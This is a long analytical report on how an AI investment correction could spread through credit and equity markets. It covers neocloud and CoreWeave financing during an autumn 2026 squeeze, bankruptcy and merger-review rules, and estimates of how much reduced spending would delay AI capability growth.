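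The Bank still thinks that, in a worse shock, investors who had lost money on shares might also cut their positions in government bonds. A hedge fund that has to repay its lenders sells whatever it can sell quickly, including sound assets. Hedge funds' share positions and investors' margin loans, which people take out to buy shares, together equal about 15% of advanced economies' output, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

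The financial system absorbed a sharp fall in shares in November, but the large borrowers kept paying, so we can't infer from this how it would handle a default by a large AI borrower. Credit for weaker AI companies had already tightened in October, but too recently for most private funds to have recorded losses from it.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), also from November, similarly concludes that euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to an AI correction but have strong links to non-banks, some of which are more vulnerable. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) adds that European investors are now directly exposed because American technology companies have been selling bonds in euros.

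AI borrowing could also raise interest rates for other borrowers, even if no one loses money on AI debt. The Bank of England thinks it may be raising real interest rates worldwide. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde (2026), told members of the European Parliament that hyperscalers' euro bonds had only small, temporary effects on similar companies' bond sales and no significant effect on government borrowing costs. She expects this bond issuance to grow substantially. The two views are compatible, because Lagarde was describing one bond market and the Bank was describing the total demand for capital.

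### The case for not worrying

Sholto Heaton, in *An AI bust could hit private credit*, argues that if lending has moved off banks' balance sheets, higher defaults could do less harm than they used to. The figures mostly support this. The 12 euro-area banks in the ECB's sample have lent about €62.5 billion to private credit, equal to 2.5% of euro-area banks' equity. The banks are repaid first, so it would take a catastrophe for them to lose half of that money, and the loss would equal a little over 1% of euro-area banks' equity.

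American private credit is also smaller relative to the economy than subprime mortgages were before the 2008 crisis. It came to about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, or 4.7% of GDP, while subprime mortgages had reached $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9%. Most private credit funds have long-term money, so they can't suffer a run. They also had about €508 billion in uninvested commitments worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, compared with €1,131 billion of existing investments. Some of those commitments could refinance sound projects after a bad year.

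AI loans are still a small part of most private credit funds' portfolios. Aldasoro and colleagues found that about a fifth of these funds lend to AI-related firms, and that such loans make up about 5% of the average fund's portfolio. If those loans lost half their value, the average portfolio would lose about 2.5%.

Sholto Heaton himself warns that before 2008, bankers also said mortgage securities were spreading risk to people who could bear it, but the losses came back to the banks. Averages are less reassuring because the ECB study found that exposures were concentrated in a few large institutions. Its figure for banks also counts only money that funds have already drawn. Tymoigne's main complaint is that funds keep adding layers of borrowing that outsiders can't see.

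In December 2025 the Bank of England announced a stress test of private markets, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025). The test suggests that regulators do not yet know where losses would fall. Those who doubt that losses would spread have the better argument about banks today, but a weaker one about the people whose money is in the funds. A pension scheme that can survive a loss still has to pass it on, through higher contributions or smaller pensions.

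### Losses on shares

Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-highest official, published the best-known estimate of the household channel in *The Economist* in October 2025. She calculated that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. American consumption growth would drop by about 3.5 percentage points, and GDP growth by about two. Americans spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so they would spend a little over $700 billion less, or three to four cents for each dollar households lost.

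At the same rate of three and a half cents per dollar, losing $14 trillion on AI-linked shares would cut spending by about $490 billion a year. This figure can be roughly compared with the debt channel in the Chicago Booth stress test.

The effect of the lenders' $140 billion loss depends on how much of it banks bear. Suppose, as in the earlier bank example, that each dollar banks lose cuts lending by nine dollars and spending by three.

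| Share of the $140 billion that falls on banks | Fall in spending |
|---|---|
| None | About $5 billion |
| A tenth | About $46 billion |
| All of it | $420 billion |

On these assumptions, the share channel is larger than the lending channel even if banks bear the entire loss, and about ten times larger if they bear a tenth. This may overstate the share channel, because people who never spent their recent share gains may not cut their spending when they lose them. It may also understate the lending channel, because lenders can frighten each other into refusing loans that would have been repaid, and the table leaves out the construction that would stop as a result.

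The balance could change as borrowing grows. Aldasoro and colleagues project that private credit to AI firms could grow from just over $200 billion to $300–600 billion by 2030. The ECB study cites market estimates that private credit could supply up to 30% of the $3 trillion needed for AI data centres over the next few years, or $900 billion. If AI debt tripled and the same proportion of it went bad, lenders would lose $420 billion. Banks would have to bear nearly two-fifths of that loss for it to reduce spending as much as the fall in shares would.

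## Which AI companies fail when lenders pull back, and who takes over their assets?

Neoclouds are the most likely to fail, because most of them earn money only by renting out AI chips. Their lenders and biggest customers are the best placed to take over their assets. The credit squeeze of October and November 2026 was a partial test of these predictions. Lenders treated neoclouds much more harshly than hyperscalers, but no large neocloud appears to have gone bankrupt by early December.

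### The squeeze of autumn 2026

Lending slowed before prices fell. Worldwide sales of AI debt dropped from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). A few huge deals can swing a monthly total, so the drop alone is weak evidence of a slowdown. But in late September Oracle sent Blue Owl, the developer of a data centre in New Mexico, a *force majeure* notice, which invokes a clause excusing a company from its obligations when events outside its control intervene. Oracle wanted to pay later if the building opened late, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), and lenders became more worried about tenants getting out of their contracts.

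CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On 13 October the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart showing that the yield on some of the company's bonds had touched 15%. Yields rise when prices fall, and a six-year bond that pays 9.675% has to drop to about 80 cents on the dollar to yield 15%.

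The next day CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15.5%. Deutscher (2026), in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*, reports that Oracle lost 8.8%, that DigitalOcean, TeraWulf and Hut 8 each lost more than 10%, and that Dell, which counts several neoclouds as customers, lost 11.3%. Some of these losses may have been unrelated to AI. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, report that high inflation figures that morning briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%. But government yields came back down the same day, apparently because nervous investors were buying safe bonds, so interest rates don't fully explain the losses.

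CoreWeave's shares lost more than a quarter of their value over the five trading days to 16 October. The yield on its bond due in 2031 briefly passed 16%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). An exchange-traded fund of American junk bonds was by then down for the year, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026).

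Investors also bought credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the price of these swaps implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. That percentage depends on how much bondholders are assumed to recover after a default. Suppose insuring $100 of debt costs $11 a year and bondholders would recover $40. The seller of the swap then risks losing $60, so the price is fair if the chance of default is about 18% a year, or just over 60% across five years. If bondholders would recover only $20, the same price implies a chance of just over half. Sellers also charge extra for taking the risk, and some buyers are banks hedging loans they have already made, so the true chance was probably lower than the price implied.

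The following week the cost of insuring debt reached a record for Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta. Bonds for Oracle's Michigan campus, issued at 98.7 cents on the dollar, fell to about 88, according to 杨 in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*. Pimco had sold half of its holding before the fall. It also stayed out of the Broadcom and Anthropic financing, an $11 billion junk-bond sale by SoftBank and the loans for Oracle's New Mexico site, but it bought $4 billion of SpaceX's debt. In early November an unnamed holder put about a dozen data-centre loans worth $500 million up for auction. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, traces part of one loan to a site where Oracle had given its notice.

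Schmedders notes that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November. Their shares rallied at the end of the month.

Some bonds had recovered earlier. In late September, investment-grade bonds that rely on a hyperscaler's rent yielded nearly 1.8 percentage points more than the hyperscaler's own bonds. By 10 November the gap had narrowed to about 1.46 points, according to 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). Pimco's strategist expected it to narrow further because permit restrictions and rising costs were delaying construction, which would reduce the supply of new bonds. Pimco still holds many of these bonds and would gain if the gap narrowed.

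CoreWeave's shares did not recover with the others. They closed at about $48 on 4 December, less than half the $109 that the trading firm Jane Street paid in April.

### Who could still borrow

Borrowing costs rose for every kind of AI borrower in the autumn, but by widely varying amounts. The table's benchmark is SOFR, the overnight interest rate on which most large American loans are based.

| Borrower | Earlier cost | Cost in the squeeze |
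|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade technology companies | About 4.6% (October 2025) | About 6% |
| Issuers of top-rated data-centre bonds | Under 5% (start of 2026) | Nearly 7% |
| CoreWeave, on loans that Meta's contracts help to repay | Benchmark plus 2.25 points (March) | Benchmark plus 3 points (December) |
| CoreWeave, on unsecured bonds | 9.675% (June) | About 15% |
| Volta Infrastructure, a neocloud, on a $5 billion loan | n/a | More than 11% |

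Lenders set CoreWeave's borrowing costs mainly according to its customers' creditworthiness. The cost of its unsecured bonds rose by more than five percentage points, while the cost of loans backed by its Meta contracts rose by only 0.75 points. The comparison is not exact, because Microsoft's contracts also backed the March loan. Feeley (2026) reports in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that even before the squeeze, an August loan to CoreWeave that relied on customers with weak or no credit ratings cost 5.5 points above the benchmark.

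Large technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone, according to 金融界. That same month Meta reported that its spending had exceeded its cash income by $2.1 billion, but it could still borrow because it has an advertising business. Some companies could also still sell shares, as Anthropic did in November. However, three smaller AI infrastructure companies, Elice, Firmus Grid and Nscale, ran into trouble with their share listings or plans for them. A weak company that loses access to debt may therefore be unable to sell shares instead, because investors in neocloud shares may be just as nervous as lenders.

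Some neoclouds borrowed for shorter periods. Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi while the junk-bond market was shut, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A bridge loan is meant to last until the borrower can sell bonds. If Nebius still can't sell bonds when the loan comes due, it has to find another lender or repay from its own cash.

Capital rules help explain the divide between strong and weak borrowers. Feeley reports that an American life insurer must hold about $1.0 million of capital against $100 million of bonds rated A−, but $9.5 million against the same amount rated B. A borrower that drops below investment grade therefore loses much of its appeal to insurers, which are among the largest buyers of data-centre debt.

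Developers also had trouble raising money, even when their tenants were strong. One hedge fund turned down a data-centre deal because a party to the contract could leave if the project ran more than three months late. The private equity firm KKR was avoiding remote sites because they would be hard to reuse after a lease ended, and Carlyle had recently walked away from several deals.

### CoreWeave's other sources of money

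CoreWeave's debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June to $46.9 billion at the end of September. Its interest bill for the quarter was $846 million and its operating income was $207 million (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). The gap exaggerates the immediate cash shortage, because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which is not a cash payment. But the company still had to borrow to build, and it planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 against revenue of about $13 billion.

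On 10 November its finance chief said that, at current yields, it would sell no more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027. That promise doesn't apply if yields fall, and he also projected up to $5 billion of new parent-level debt over the same period.

CoreWeave plans to rely mainly on customer prepayments and loans for particular customer contracts. It says these loans can cover 70% to 100% of the cost of the equipment. It told investors that customers had paid something in advance on 70% of this year's deals, and that it would collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

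On 7 December it announced a package of about $9.5 billion and said that its existing contracts now had funding through 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*. The money comes from four sources:

- A six-year loan of $4.3 billion will buy Nvidia equipment for Meta's contract. Lenders offered to put in more than $8 billion, as EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports.
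- Jane Street is paying $3 billion for shares and share-like warrants.
- CoreWeave has sold about $650 million of shares on the open market.
- A new customer is to prepay more than $1.5 billion.

Jane Street is paying $60 a share for 50 million CoreWeave shares, above the market price of $48, but it also receives the right to buy another 50 million at $95. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values that right at $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion. Subtracting that value from what Jane Street pays leaves a price of $28 to $42 a share, which is below the market price. Jane Street is also a CoreWeave customer with a $6 billion cloud contract, so the deal is partly circular.

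Prepayments move some of the risk from lenders to customers. If CoreWeave failed before providing the computing, a customer that had prepaid would probably have to seek repayment as one of its creditors. Prepayments also leave CoreWeave with less money coming in later, when it still has to run the chips.

The parent company's own debts remain CoreWeave's weak point. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that 43% to 62% of the principal CoreWeave has to repay in 2027 is not part of the loans tied to particular contracts. The parent has to repay that share with whatever cash is left over from the contracts and with newly raised money.

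### Musk's prediction and CoreWeave's reply

On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres, and that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation". Musk has a commercial interest in the matter, because SpaceX, which he runs, competes with neoclouds for chips and loans. In the same post he said SpaceX was safe because it had already borrowed $40 billion and earns money from its Starlink satellites. Palihapitiya, whose chart had helped to start the sell-off, owns land with power connections and could gain if neoclouds had to give up theirs.

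The evidence supports Musk's reasoning better than his description of the market. CoreWeave and Volta both borrowed billions at the height of the squeeze or soon after, so lenders had not stopped lending. But CoreWeave got its cheap loan because Meta, which has plenty of other income, will provide the money to repay it.

The research firm Gartner made a similar forecast on 14 October. Osmonbekov reports it as a prediction that 80% of neoclouds will stop operating by 2030. Edwards (2026), in *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI ‘neocloud’ provider will claw its*, reports that they will stop operating *independently*, which would include companies that a rival buys. The two versions imply very different losses for lenders. The forecast also counts companies, not computing capacity, so if 160 of 200 neoclouds disappeared but all were small, most of the industry's chips might stay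 with the same owners.

CoreWeave replied that lenders distinguish between companies with signed contracts and those building in the hope of finding tenants. CoreWeave investor Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital told Edwards that the company's $103.7 billion of contracts in June are take-or-pay and that customers cannot cancel them. About 41% of that, $42.5 billion, was due by the end of 2028.

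This largely answers the fear that customers will leave, but CoreWeave may still be unable to pay its debts. Customers pay only for computing that CoreWeave delivers, and the company hasn't finished the data centres it needs to deliver it. If lenders stopped funding construction partway through, much of the backlog would never become revenue. The December package reduces that risk, but construction delays could still let customers out of their contracts.

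Feeley expects most neoclouds to fail when a loan falls due, rather than because customers disappear. If so, the most exposed companies are those with short-term loans and weak customers, followed by developers with a half-finished building and a tenant who may leave. CoreWeave has stronger customers, but the parent company's bondholders would lose money well before the lenders financing its Meta contract. Oracle has a large software business but also a lot of debt, so its risk falls between that of the neoclouds and the other hyperscalers.

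AI labs with little debt can still run out of money for salaries and computing if shareholders stop investing. If a lab failed, its suppliers would lose revenue, which could make a neocloud default on its debts. OpenAI, for example, is one of CoreWeave's biggest customers.

### What happens to the chips, leases and power

Customers of a failed neocloud may notice little at first, because in an American bankruptcy the company can usually keep operating while a court supervises a sale or a plan to cut its debts. An adviser told Kulp for *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (2026) that the assets pass to a new owner, probably at a new price.

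**Chips** are easy to move and sell, but their price falls quickly. Feeley cites an index in which the short-term rent for an H100 fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. Rent is only a rough guide to resale value, because buyers also consider the chip's remaining working life and electricity use.

**Leases** are worth something to a buyer only if the rent is below the market rate. American bankruptcy law lets the failed company transfer a lease to a buyer or abandon it. In a slump it would abandon expensive leases, and the law limits the developer's claim for lost future rent to between one and three years' rent. The developer, and the lenders who financed its building, then have to find another tenant.

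A failed company's most valuable asset may be its customer contracts. A contract with Microsoft signed when prices were high is worth more than the chips used to fulfill it. A new operator can usually take over the contract if it provides the same service, but Microsoft could leave if an interruption lasted long enough to breach it.

Feeley argues that **power connections** will hold their value while chips lose theirs, so lenders who valued only the chips have judged their security by the wrong asset. He cites Berkeley Lab research that found the median American power project finished in 2025 took 61 months from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. That figure covers power stations and batteries that supply the grid. Data centres, which draw power from it, may have a shorter or longer wait.

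One precedent is Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company that went bankrupt in December 2022 after the price of bitcoin collapsed. It left bankruptcy in January 2024 with some of its lenders as shareholders, and within months CoreWeave had agreed to rent much of Core Scientific's power capacity for AI. CoreWeave could use the sites and their electricity but not the mining machines. The timing was lucky, though, because demand for AI computing had soared during the bankruptcy.

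Power would be less scarce in an AI correction, since developers would cancel projects and give up their places in the queue for power. Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, which costs $8.2 billion, illustrates the effect on lenders. Suppose a neocloud borrowed 75% of the cost, about $6.2 billion, and fails two years after the campus opens, before repaying any principal. If it fails alone, assume the chips have lost 57% of their value and buyers will pay $1 billion extra for a site with power. If it fails when everyone is selling, assume the chips sell for 20% of their cost and the site for 60%.

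| | Original cost | One neocloud fails | General correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Building and power connection | $2.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $6.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Lenders' loss | n/a | $0.2 billion | $3.5 billion |

The power connection cost only about $0.4 billion. Buyers who are desperate to start quickly might pay enough for it to cover the lenders' losses, but otherwise it is too small a part of the campus to make up for the chips' lost value. So Feeley is probably right that sites will hold their value better than chips, but that would not be enough to protect someone who has lent mostly against chips.

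### Who can buy

Several natural buyers of AI assets have income from other businesses, whereas in a fire sale the natural buyers are also short of money, as telecoms carriers were in 2001. Microsoft could buy the data centres it already rents from CoreWeave. Feeley expects hyperscalers, other investment-grade companies and state-backed investors to buy sites that already have power for a fraction of what they cost to build.

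These buyers may not want the assets, however. Markets expect the five largest hyperscalers to spend more than $1.2 trillion a year over the next two years, but Pimco expects them to cut or postpone some of that spending. A company that is cancelling its own data centres has little reason to buy another unless the price is very low or it already has customers in that location.

Nvidia has a different motive. Thousands of used chips sold at once would compete with its new ones, so Nvidia might pay to keep a large customer running. Its promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032 already commits it to some of this support.

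Lenders can also take the assets. In a bankruptcy auction, a lender with a claim on the assets can usually bid the money it is owed instead of cash. If the lenders on the model campus think $2.7 billion is too little, they can bid part of their $6.2 billion claim, take ownership and hire someone to run the site. This works best for lenders who know the business, such as Blackstone, which has owned the data-centre company QTS since 2021 and whose funds lent to CoreWeave. A pension fund that bought a small share of the loan would probably prefer cash.

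Investors can also take over a data centre by buying its debt first. An investor who buys a loan for 60 cents on the dollar in an auction like November's, and then takes the data centre when the borrower defaults, has in effect paid 40% less than the loan's face value for it. The original lender bears that 40% loss even if the final owner does well.

### Mergers after a fall in share prices

When share prices fall, the owners and managers of companies with little debt decide whether to sell, and they can wait for a better offer as long as their cash lasts. A buyer can pay with its own shares, which avoids borrowing but makes the price depend on how well the buyer does. If both companies' shares fall by half, an exchange of shares still divides the combined company in the same proportions, so a general slump need not stop a merger.

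An acquisition paid for in shares is harder to complete when the buyer's share price falls further than the seller's. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion, offering only its own shares, with a fixed number for each Core Scientific share. CoreWeave's share price then dropped, which cut the value of the offer, and Core Scientific's shareholders voted it down that October. CoreWeave's shares now trade at about $48, which would make such a purchase even harder.

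An AI lab's researchers are valuable to a buyer, but lenders cannot seize them because they can resign. If a lab's shares lose much of their value, so do its employees' stock options, and a richer rival can hire the team. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the lab Inflection, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection's investors got money back, and the company continued in a different business but largely stopped competing to build leading models.

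Creditors, by contrast, need to recover a debt by a deadline, so they will generally prefer the highest bid, even if it comes from the company's largest competitor. But they can also swap a bankrupt neocloud's debt for shares and keep it running, as lenders to many telecoms carriers did after 2001. The neocloud could then operate with lower costs than its rivals. A shake-out driven by debt could therefore leave more independent companies than a series of friendly mergers, if enough lenders are willing to become owners.

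Creditors will mostly decide what happens to neoclouds and developers, because these companies own assets that a new operator can run. A lab that loses its team has little left to reorganise, so shareholders and employees will mostly decide what happens to labs.

### Merger review and the failing-firm defence

Under the Clayton Act, US regulators can go to court to block a takeover that may substantially lessen competition. Companies planning a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days while officials decide whether to investigate. For many sales out of bankruptcy the wait is 15 days, because a failing business can lose customers and staff quickly. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information.

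The merging companies may argue that the target would have failed anyway, so buying it removes no competitor. American courts have accepted this defence in principle since 1930, but they rarely let a merger through because of it. Under the agencies' 2023 guidelines, the companies have to show three things:

1. The target faces "the grave probability of a business failure".
2. It has little or no prospect of reorganising successfully in bankruptcy.
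3. The buyer is the only one available, and the target has made a genuine effort to find others who would harm competition less.

A neocloud with sound contracts and too much debt would easily meet the first condition during a squeeze. It would struggle with the second, because bankruptcy can cut its debts and leave the business running, as Core Scientific's did. The third is also hard to meet, because an investment fund or the neocloud's own lenders could often take over. Regulators can count any offer above the assets' liquidation value as an alternative, even one well below the hyperscaler's. Creditors would recover less if regulators insisted on the lower bid, so they would have reason to argue that the other buyers were not serious.

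A lab fits the conditions of the failing-firm defence in merger law better than an indebted company does. If the lab has run out of money and its researchers have offers elsewhere, a court cannot reorganise it by cutting its debts, because it has none. But a lab's managers can usually tell months ahead that it will fail, and regulators would want to know why they had not looked for other buyers then.

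If the target is struggling but not about to fail, the buyer can make a weaker argument, that the target's market share overstates how strongly it will compete in future. For example, the target may be unable to afford the next generation of chips. Judges can weigh this argument alongside other evidence. It could matter a great deal after a correction, when last year's market shares would be a poor guide to who could still compete.

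A regulator that examined only formal takeovers could miss much of the consolidation that follows a credit squeeze. A hyperscaler that rents a building after a neocloud abandons the lease has not bought a company, and hiring a team can look like ordinary recruitment. Britain's competition authority nevertheless decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff was a merger, because the team and its know-how amounted to a business. It then cleared the deal.

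## How much would a correction slow AI development?

If a correction halved AI spending for two years, it would delay AI development by roughly two years, according to a simple calculation that assumes capability keeps pace with computing power. Progress would slow but not stop, because companies would keep running their existing chips and buying more, even on a reduced budget. A squeeze on credit alone would probably cause a shorter delay. A fall in share prices would most hurt labs that spend more than they earn.

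### From spending to computing power

Developers have improved AI largely by using more computing power, both to train models and to run the experiments behind them. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers did this by buying more and better chips and training for longer.

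The computing power the industry buys in a year equals its spending multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Suppose spending grows 70% a year and a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. Each year's purchases are then 1.7 × 1.4, or about 2.4, times the previous year's. If purchases had been growing at this pace for a long time and reached 100 units last year, the industry now owns about 172 units. The table shows what happens next under three assumptions about spending.

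| Spending next year | Units bought | Units owned at the end of the year | Growth in units owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% | 238 | 410 | 2.4 times |
| Stays flat | 140 | 312 | 1.8 times |
| Halves | 70 | 242 | 1.4 times |

If spending halved, purchases would fall to 70% of the previous year's, but the installed stock would still grow by 40%. The stock would shrink only if operators retired more than they bought that year. Ageing alone wouldn't cause that, because only about 3% of the stock would be more than four years old, but a wave of bankruptcies that left new data centres idle could.

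The real figures are close to the invented ones. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital spending at the five largest cloud companies has grown 70% a year since early 2023. Over the same period, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year (plausible range 36% to 66%). Multiplying the two central estimates implies that the computing power bought grows 2.5 times a year, which matches Epoch's count of the chips sold.

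However, chips improve unevenly from year to year. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar bought 23% more performance in 2024 than in 2023, and 91% more in 2025 than in 2024. Flat spending would have bought that much more computing power each year. A correction that arrived with a new generation of chips would therefore slow AI development less than one that arrived between generations. Nvidia could also cut its prices in a slump, because it earns high margins.

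Spending may level off even without a correction. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts expecting $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. So from 2028 the table's "flat" row is close to this forecast.

### From computing power to capability

The most useful published model of a slowdown comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by *time horizon*, the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The evaluation group METR devised the measure. Their argument has four steps:

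1. A model's time horizon depends on its training computing power multiplied by the quality of its algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. Over time, the growth rate of algorithm quality settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computing power.
3. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the link between them must also have been steady.
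4. The growth rate of time horizons is therefore a constant multiplied by the growth rate of research computing power. If one halves, so does the other.

These are compound growth rates, so something that doubles every year grows at half the rate of something that quadruples every year.

The researchers tested the link by comparing models of different sizes within two openly available families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms and differ mainly in computing power. A single straight line on a logarithmic scale explained about 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't regard the test as decisive.

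The paper then applies the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, which slow after about 2028. In this projection, AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, at 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. These dates are outdated because they assume that time horizons double every seven months, and METR estimated in November 2026 that they now double about every 3.6 months. But the proportional rule can still give a rough idea of how much a correction would slow progress.

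Suppose research always gets the same share of the installed stock in the earlier illustration, and that spending returns to 70% annual growth after two bad years.

| Spending in the two bad years | Growth in units owned over two years | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.7 times | None |
| Flat in both years | 2.9 times | 1.2 years |
| Halves, then stays there | 2.0 times | 2.0 years |

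In the last case the industry buys 98 units in the second year, about what it bought two years earlier, and its purchases grow from there. The delay lasts because spending never catches up with its old path.

The result depends heavily on what spending would have done without the correction. If spending was going to level off and returned to that level after two years, the halving would leave the industry with a third less computing power after two years than it would otherwise have had, but only 14% less after four. Purchases in later years would be as large as they would have been without the correction, so the missing chips would soon be a small share of the total.

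Most published scenarios of an AI bust don't cover its effect on AI capabilities. S&P Global's *AI Bubble Bursting Would Wipe Out 2.5 Million Jobs* (2025), for example, models employment in the American technology sector. Whitfill and colleagues have a web tool that converts any spending path into a projection of time horizons, so a reader can enter a crash in spending, but their own forecast assumes a planned slowdown.

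### Epoch AI's study of financing

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that a shortage of money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power at the leading labs. It uses Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The study traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that buildout, much of it arranged before the company's revenue soared:

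- About $34.5 billion is the debt of the vehicle that Apollo and Blackstone set up in June. It pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which Anthropic leases for five years.
- About $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic.

Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google covers some of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Both suppliers gain when customers install more TPUs, so they have a reason to take on this risk.

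Broadcom does not support $4.5 billion of the chip debt, which investors bought at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest supported portion. Broadcom's promise is worth at most that difference of 2.75 percentage points to lenders, because the higher rate also compensates them for being repaid last. Some lenders were therefore willing to rely on Anthropic and its chips at an interest rate that Anthropic could accept.

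Epoch AI reasons that if lenders would do this for a small lab, they should do more for a large one. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. Each deal that performs well gives lenders a record they can use to judge the next one.

The study appeared on 12 August, two months before the credit squeeze, so it shows what lenders will do when they are confident. Anthropic is also the most favourable case, since no other company of its size has grown as fast. TeraWulf and Hut 8, which are developing two of the five data centres, each lost more than a tenth of their market value on 14 October. A squeeze would probably disrupt the next deal more than this one, because the chip lenders have already committed their money and release it in about 16 stages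 as equipment arrives.

### When credit dries up

Hyperscalers could keep building without new loans, though more slowly. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027. Brill manages bonds for Invesco, which may own these companies' debt. Without borrowing, hyperscalers could still spend about $900 billion of the $1.1 trillion that analysts expect that year, still more than they spent in 2026. If performance per dollar rose 40%, that would buy about 1.6 times as much computing power as the year before.

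That is a rough upper limit. The two forecasts may not count the same companies, and hyperscalers also have old debts to repay and shareholders who expect dividends. Hyperscalers might make up some of the difference by selling shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion that way.

Developers and neoclouds have no such cushion, so construction at their unfinished sites would stop first. Brill says that bond investors already prefer completed projects to ones under construction and want faster repayment. A half-built data centre provides no computing power, so if a lender refuses funding late in construction, most of the money already spent is wasted, at least until somebody else finishes the building.

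But lenders are only one possible cause of delay. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to be finished in March 2026, but Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that it may not have full power until the middle of 2027. Plans to add nearly another gigawatt fell through for operational and financial reasons, even though the developers had secured financing, while the main campus continued to supply OpenAI. If the industry is already missing its deadlines, some projects cancelled in a squeeze would not have opened on time anyway.

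New owners who bought existing chips at a discount during a squeeze could also afford to rent them out for less, but rents depend on supply and demand. If demand kept growing while construction stopped, chips would become scarcer and rents would rise. Rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were buying all the capacity they could. They would fall sharply only if lenders had pulled back because demand was weak.

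Leading labs could also keep growing by taking capacity from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Suppose their share is now 25% and a correction slows growth in the world's computing power to 1.4-fold a year. If the two labs' computing power still grew 2.4-fold a year, they would use 43% of the total after one year and 73% after two. They could therefore keep up that growth for a year or two despite a slowdown in construction, if they could afford to outbid other users.

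### When labs can't sell shares

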